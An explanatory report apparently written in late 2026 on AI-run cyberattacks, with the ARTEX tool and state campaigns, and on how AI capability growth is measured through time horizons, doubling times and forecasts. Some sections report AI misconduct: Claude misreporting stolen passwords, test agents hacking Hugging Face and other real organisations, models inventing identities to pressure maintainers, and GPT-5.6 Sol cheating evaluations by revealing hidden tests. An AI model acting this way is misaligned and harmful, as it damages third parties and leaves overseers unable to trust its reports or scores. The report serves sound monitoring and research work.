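Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by volume. It mapped the targets' systems, found flaws and wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved each move from exploration to attack, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

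Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle is probably smaller now, because the Astra models reliably produced a correct password hash on Zero Energy without anyone checking their work along the way.

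The attackers mostly used standard open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. A skilled team could have carried out the same attacks with those tools, but would have needed far more people to work on so many targets at once.

The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic holds the records and its report lists no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacking machines. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes another suspected China-linked group using agents against Asian technology firms. This makes Anthropic's general account more believable but doesn't confirm the 80% to 90% figure.

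### State and criminal use in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail about later cases, including technical traces for several. The table covers four operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attackers | What Claude did | What people did | One known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Ran much of the phishing and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Directed the intrusions and refined the automated workflows | Theft of over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
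| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Explored victims' systems, wrote scripts and collected data | Set general goals and demanded ransoms | Theft of over a terabyte of data from a technology provider |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched security products for new flaws, even while the operators were away | Built the workflows and took part in the intrusions | Theft of student data from an education company |
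| A French-speaking political activist | Helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented WordPress flaw and managed other agents | Chose political targets and used stolen access to AI models | Theft of about 140,000 records, some with people's political opinions |

Conventional tools would have been enough for parts of these operations. Criminals were scanning the internet for exposed passwords long before they had language models. Using AI to rebuild malware is a clearer change, because attackers used to need time to develop new tools after defenders learned to detect the old ones. The Russian group's agents kept changing the malware until security products no longer detected it.

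Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its cases only partly support this. The Russian group matches public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, an experienced espionage group, and one of the Chinese students was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The activist's case supports the conclusion better, because the activist worked alone on a campaign that might once have needed a team.

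Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical of misuse. It found no malicious hacking that used its Fable or Mythos models, so the attackers did this damage with less capable ones.

### ARTEX and similar tools

By autumn 2026, attackers could download a ready-made scaffold instead of building their own. ARTEX, an open-source program released in July, takes a goal in ordinary language and directs several agents to pursue it. The user connects it to a model from another company. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces a 13 November alert in which the FBI reported that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and had no observable safeguards against requests presented as security testing. ARTEX's developer said it was for authorised tests and withdrew it in October, but copies remain available.

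The alert links ARTEX to the theft of the personal information of roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), the attacker behind the theft also used Claude Code. South Korean police separately arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX.

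The number of organisations that agents attack can be much larger than the number they break into.

| Campaign | Targets | Known break-ins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" | Anthropic |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group using ARTEX, 2026 | Over 200 | At least 9 | iAfrica |
| Customers of ConnectWise, a backup provider, October 2026 | Over 2,250 | At least 162 | iAfrica |

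Some news reports have confused attempted sign-ins with break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) said the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the FBI was counting attempted sign-ins. The known break-ins are about 7% of that number. Accounts of Vapor Panda also conflict. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) gives about 140 breaches in 11 days. The security company CrowdStrike is the original source for both that figure and the lower one, "at least 9", which is safer to use until someone explains the difference.

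The agents' own records aren't enough to establish what they achieved. Amazon captured ARTEX activity on decoy systems in October and November, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that the company couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Claude's false claims in 2025 are a good reason to be cautious about what agents report.

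With ARTEX, people set the goal and choose the model, and agents can do most of the searching, breaking in and stealing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. A person with conventional tools could probably have got into many of the same systems, though more slowly and at greater cost. The NCSC also says the activity is easy to detect and that standard security practices would prevent nearly all of what it has seen.

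### Attacks on government systems in late 2026

On 27 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, announced disruption to some online services and later confirmed a cyberattack. Three days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*.

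The attack is well established, but the claim that AI played a role is still provisional. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) points out that the government hasn't named the tools or the attackers, and that Burnham's statement isn't a completed forensic finding. The department had found no evidence of customer data loss. Engadget called the incident an "AI-powered hack", which goes further than the public evidence. Nobody outside the investigation can yet tell what a model did, what people did, or whether an ordinary automated script could have done the same.

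AI's role in recent attacks on US agencies is even less certain. LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials increasingly suspect China-linked hackers of using ARTEX. The attacks affected an unclassified CIA system, an FBI crime database and the Department of Agriculture. The agencies have not officially confirmed a Chinese link, and the full extent of the intrusions is unknown.

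On 30 November, the FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift, in which all 55 of its field offices help organisations defend themselves against AI-run attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an emergency bulletin the next day. CISA had observed attackers using ARTEX and four similar tools. These announcements are strong evidence that criminals and spies use such tools, but they don't establish who attacked a particular agency or how.

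### Models that attacked real systems during tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

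The people who designed the test hadn't told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. This is the best confirmed of these incidents, because Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI did, and METR and another outside group, Redwood, published reports on it. It is also evidence that agents can break into a working company's systems, which AISI's ranges couldn't show.

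Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Most of the public information about these cases comes from Anthropic.

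AISI noticed an incident of its own on 28 July, when unusual data transfers left its research systems. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that two models took 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs. They tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented online identities to press its maintainers to approve it. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they hadn't escaped from a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards, and it accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. AISI published the account itself, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident the same day.

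OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website on 29 July, during a test by Irregular. The test was supposed to have no internet access, and the model mistook the site for part of the exercise. A conventional scanner given the wrong address could have made a similar mistake, but it would not have invented people to win over a maintainer or organised an attack with hundreds of other agents.

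AISI later tested for this behaviour in simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. These rates come from one simulation and can't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

### Why attack counts are hard to interpret

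Official British statistics don't yet show an AI-driven increase in cyberattacks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. The NCSC supported 337 of the victims and classed 80 incidents as nationally significant. In May 2025, a minister said there had been almost 2,000 reports and almost 90 "significant" attacks the previous year, according to CNA's *Britain to face more cyberattacks as AI adoption grows, minister says* (2025).

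The two sets of figures may use different categories, and the newer count ends just before the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September. The counts can also change sharply for other reasons. The minister said the most severe attacks had tripled in one year, to 12, well before ARTEX's release.

According to the FBI alert, more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet in early November. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that a security company found 10,848 services running ARTEX or similar programs. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and one installation can be used to attack many organisations or none.

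Model developers can count misuse only on their own systems. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to create attack tools. The number of bans rises when Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, even if misuse stays the same. The count also leaves out anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

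Evidence about speed has a similar weakness because it comes from selected fast cases. The FBI says some ARTEX users went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and one ShinyHunters affiliate took about as long to turn a stolen login token into full control of a victim's cloud systems. To show that AI made attacks faster, researchers would need to compare the times of many attacks with and without it, including failed ones.

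Even a reliable count of attacks involving AI wouldn't show how many of them AI had caused. Suppose a country records 1,000 attacks one year and 1,300 the next, and investigators find that 400 of the 1,300 involved AI. The attackers might have carried out all 400 without AI, in which case something else caused the increase. Or AI might have caused more than 300 extra attacks while better security prevented other attacks.

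Decoy systems like Amazon's could provide better data if researchers kept the same number running for years and recorded every attempt to break in. This would measure how often attackers try, but not how often they succeed against organisations with real defences.

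## How the pace of progress is measured

Researchers measure how fast models are improving by giving successive models the same tasks and calculating a rate of growth from the results. This gives a clearer view than counts of real attacks, which are a poor guide to progress. The rate still depends on the tasks and the unit of measurement as well as the models.

### Why percentages make poor growth curves

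On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored nearly twice that, 86.4%, in 2023. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, which left the test little room to show further improvement. Judged by MMLU alone, AI progress would therefore seem to have almost stopped.

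Percentages also depend on the mix of questions. Suppose an older model can answer only easy questions, while a newer one can answer easy and medium ones. Here is how they would do on two tests of 100 questions:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 90% |
| Test B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 60% |

Both tests rank the models correctly, but the improvement is four times as large on test A. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks in general can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because one more point doesn't always mean the same amount of extra ability.

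When models score near the maximum on a test, researchers can switch to a harder one, but scores on the two tests aren't comparable. To plot progress over many years on one curve, they need a unit that applies to both easy and hard tasks.

### From human times to a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR gives time horizons, the lengths of task a model can complete with success rates of 50% and 80%.

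METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 70, because it gives more weight to the slowest time. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

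METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and a and b are fitted parameters. A higher a means a more capable model, and a higher b means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The logarithm makes each doubling of task length count the same, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two.

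Suppose the fit for an invented model gives a = 4 and b = 1.

| Human time | log₂ t | a − b × log₂ t | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | −2 | 12% |

To find the horizon h at any success level q, turn the formula around:

log₂ h = (a − ln(q ÷ (1 − q))) ÷ b

At q = 50%, the logarithm of q ÷ (1 − q) is zero, so log₂ h is 4 and the horizon is 16 minutes. At q = 80%, the logarithm is 1.39, so log₂ h is 2.61 and the horizon is about 6 minutes.

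The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be much wider in practice. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a slope b of about 0.4. At that slope, the model still has a 40% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

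A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every five-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

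### From horizons to a doubling time

If horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms lie on a straight line when plotted against release date:

log₂ h = c + s × m

where m is the release date in months, c is the starting level and s is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time is 1 ÷ s. Suppose three invented models have these 50% horizons:

| Release | Horizon | log₂ h |
|---|---|---|
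| Month 0 | 16 minutes | 4.00 |
| Month 6 | 24 minutes | 4.58 |
| Month 12 | 64 minutes | 6.00 |

The standard way to fit the line, least squares, measures each date from the average date, month 6. It multiplies each of these differences by log₂ h, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared differences:

s = (−6 × 4.00 + 0 × 4.58 + 6 × 6.00) ÷ (36 + 0 + 36) = 12 ÷ 72 = 1/6

The horizon therefore doubles every six months. But the doubling time would be 12 months if the newest model's horizon were really 32 minutes, and four months if it were 128 minutes. The newest model strongly influences the trend, and its horizon is usually the hardest to measure.

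If horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ D) per year. That factor is 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9 for one of 4.7 months.

Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes exponential growth. In 2025, METR compared an exponential trend with linear and hyperbolic ones and found that the exponential fitted much better. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. This is reasonable for describing the past, though the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

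### The software and cyber series

METR measures horizons mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. AISI uses the same basic method, with several differences, on its narrower set of security tasks. The table describes both series as of spring 2026.

| | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 228, mostly software-related | 95 self-contained security tasks |
| Human times | Measured for most tasks | Measured for over a third, estimated for the rest |
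| Main success level | 50%, with 80% also published | 80% |
| Token limit | Checked to see that the model had enough | 2.5 million per attempt |
| Longest tasks | About 30 hours | 12 hours |

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate does not directly measure how well Sonnet does on software tasks, or what it could do with more tokens.

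In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months for models released since 2019. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) reported that the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones. Although the models were unchanged, the new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

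Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, so they are less certain than METR's earlier ones.

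| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| METR, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data at 80% success, calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, November 2026, reported by Faisal | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| METR since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

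The yearly figures make small differences between estimates look large. AISI got a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data by using the 80% success level and starting with o1-preview. METR's estimate of 89 days uses the 50% level and an earlier starting point, and METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting a few weeks after publishing it. A difference of a month between two estimates may therefore come entirely from the method. By all these estimates, the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling in well under a year.

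### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

A time-horizon test has to include tasks that the model usually fails. Without them, the results don't show the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%, and a horizon of 20 hours may fit the data almost as well as one of 100 hours.

AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of these tasks. The lower end of each model's range was still informative, but the upper end was very uncertain.

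METR had the same problem. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which was then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

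Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon difficult to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three incompatible horizons for Sol, depending on how it treated the cheating.

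Scoring rules can make such a large difference because the fitted curves are so flat. With a curve like Opus 4.5's, if a change in scoring raised the success rate on five-hour tasks from 50% to 60% and had a matching effect at other lengths, the 50% horizon would double from five hours to ten.

Longer tasks would help with saturation, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do it. METR's November update adds much longer tasks, but their lengths seem to be estimates, so the newest horizons may depend less on measured human times than the older ones did.

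METR also uses other kinds of evidence. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested it on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Five tasks can reveal a lot about what a model does well, but they are too few for a reliable growth curve.

### How token limits change the trend

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable over time, but it holds newer models back most, because they make better use of extra tokens. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limits changes both how much the best models can do and how fast they appear to improve.

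An invented example shows how this can happen. The newer of these two models came out a year after the older one.

| Token limit | Older model's horizon | Newer model's horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 months |
| High | 40 minutes | 10 hours 40 minutes | 3 months |

The horizon doubles twice in the year with the low limit and four times with the high limit, although the models are the same. AISI's cyber trend could therefore understate how quickly the skills of a well-funded attacker are growing.

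A high token limit can also distort comparisons, because if testers use more tokens on each new model, part of the rise in horizons comes from the larger budget. The fairest comparison would show each model's horizon at several token budgets and what each budget costs in money, since token prices also change.

### Objections to METR's tasks and testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin raises more basic objections to METR's original study, arguing that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, most of them from its own professional circle.

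METR had itself listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, nobody else is involved, the environment changes little unless the agent changes it, and single mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", or how far they share the complications of real work. Witkin notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the main result. Those models are now well out of date, but the objection still applies to any trend measured mainly on tidy tasks.

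METR accepts much of this in its general answers about the method. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can automate jobs, and that scores drop substantially when judges assess the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who does might need much less time.

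In its original study, METR used 286 successful attempts by human testers to time 97 of its tasks, or about three per task. It found the testers mostly through its employees' contacts and describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended leading universities. They are suitable for setting an expert standard, but three people are too few to give a precise time for one task.

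Witkin also objects that METR paid testers by the hour, so slower work earned more. But METR asked them to work as fast as possible and offered bonuses for success and for the fastest time. Under the bonus rules Witkin describes, a tester paid $75 an hour for a task that took four hours on average could earn another $75 by taking an extra hour, but might lose a $300 speed bonus. The incentive to work slowly was therefore weaker than he suggests, though it may have affected testers who didn't expect to be fastest.

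An opposite bias probably makes the recorded times for hard tasks too short. METR counts only successful attempts, and emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that testers failed if they gave up or ran out of time after eight hours. The people who finished hard tasks were probably faster than those who didn't.

These errors are more likely to distort the length of a horizon than its growth rate. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. The growth rate is wrong if the errors are proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. In the earlier example with three models, halving only the newest model's horizon changed the doubling time from six months to 12. Witkin's objections therefore matter most for long tasks, which have fewer timings.

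Contamination could also distort the trend. Witkin estimates that about a third of the tasks METR took from HCAST, its main set of software tasks, have public solutions. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions, METR will overestimate how quickly they are improving. METR has since changed its tasks, so this share may have changed too.

METR's *Featured Research* summarises an analysis of nine benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and self-driving. The analysis found rates of improvement generally similar to the original seven-month doubling, which gives the trend some support from other fields. The horizons differed greatly between fields, so a model's software horizon can't be assumed to apply to other work.

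Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on actual research work than METR's trend implies. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than people extrapolating from METR's chart had expected. Four months is a short period, but evidence of this kind could show whether progress on tidy tasks carries over to real work. Faisal reports that in METR's latest tests, models still did worse than people on work that requires judgement.

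### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to measure progress is to combine many benchmarks without using human times at all. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It builds on Ho and colleagues' method for placing models on one scale. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score as

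1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer chooses all the values together so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

Suppose α is 1, an older model has a capability of 2, and a newer one has a capability of 4. On a benchmark with difficulty 2, they should score 50% and 88%. On a harder one with difficulty 4, they should score 12% and 50%. Each model's score changes with the test, but the gap in capability is two points on both. The index can also compare models that never took the same test, provided that results from other models link the tests. When a benchmark saturates, researchers can add harder ones and keep the same scale.

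The formula resembles the one for time horizons, except that it estimates difficulty from the models' scores instead of from how long people take. This avoids the cost of hiring testers, but the points have no meaning outside the index. A model with twice as many points isn't twice as capable, so growth is usually given in points per year. Comparing growth between periods assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down, an assumption Lewis doubts.

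Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of progress for acceleration. It fitted different curves to past results and checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. This makes it harder for a complicated curve to rank best just by fitting noise. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

### METR's report on acceleration at Anthropic

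Public benchmarks cover only models that developers have released. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI in its own research. They studied internal data and interviewed Anthropic employees.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's interpretation that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at its earlier pace. Overall, METR judged that progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would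 not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The result depends heavily on which data are used. An earlier estimate, published with the Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation METR offers is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

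The comparison also depends on the earlier period, which METR says may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's earlier rate of progress had been 30% higher, the same recent gains would amount to an acceleration of about 1.5 times instead of 1.9 times. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other kinds of work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Its best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI use accounts for about 80% of it. Anthropic's researchers mostly used models as assistants, and people still directed the work. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company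 by the same amount.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment for the work and was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But outsiders can't check the redacted evidence and have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

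METR also compared its findings with a risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by exactly how much.

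METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, compute or new methods would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

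## How forecasts have fared and how to make one

Anyone with a doubling time can extend the trend to predict when AI will reach a given level of capability. How much to trust that prediction depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were. Enough of them included a number and a deadline to provide a rough track record.

### Forecasts since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that models would reach on four benchmarks. For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual best scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasts were too high on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of how well image-recognition systems cope with deliberately altered pictures.

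In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so one miss proves little, but both groups also underestimated AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, though many of its questions are about future years.

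AISI also underestimated progress. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, but two did. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Engadget. AISI doesn't seem to have published a probability, so it is hard to judge how wrong the forecast was. If the institute put the chance of a solution at 40%, the result was only a mild surprise.

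Other forecasters expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In April, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon takes over most AI research. One curve in its forecast reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August, METR estimated its 80% time horizon at 25 minutes. Readers of *tdko's Shortform* (2025) saw this as strong evidence against the curve. They also pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was about 75%, while AI 2027 had predicted 85% by the end of August. The AI Futures Project later judged that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025.

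The curve was wrong by months rather than years. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for the best model in METR's data, which came out in April 2026. By autumn, some readers thought AI 2027 had been too cautious. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR estimates progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as before, which is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

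Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's later estimate.

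| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Progress was |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Best MATH score of 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% | Faster |
| August 2021 | Best MMLU score of 57.1% in June 2022 | 67.5% | Faster |
| 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (specialists) chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 | Faster |
| April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | About 75% | Slower |
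| April 2025 | Four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025 | 3.1 hours in April 2026 | Slower |
| Before December 2026 | No model released in 2026 solves Zero Energy | Two did | Faster |

The forecasts tended to underestimate progress, especially those from forecasters with no particular commitment to a fast scenario. But the list is short, and people remember forecasts that failed badly better than ones that came close. The misses also aren't independent, because a single development, such as reasoning models, can make many forecasts wrong at once. The record is a good reason to give more probability to early dates, but not to believe whichever forecast is fastest.

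### A worked extrapolation

AISI's cyber results provide a simple example. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The longest task in its collection takes 12 hours, or 720 minutes. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(720 ÷ 16) = log₂ 45 = 5.5

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait.

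| Doubling time | Wait | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months (AISI's estimate of February 2026) | 26 months | November 2027 |
| 8 months (AISI's estimate of November 2025) | 44 months | May 2029 |

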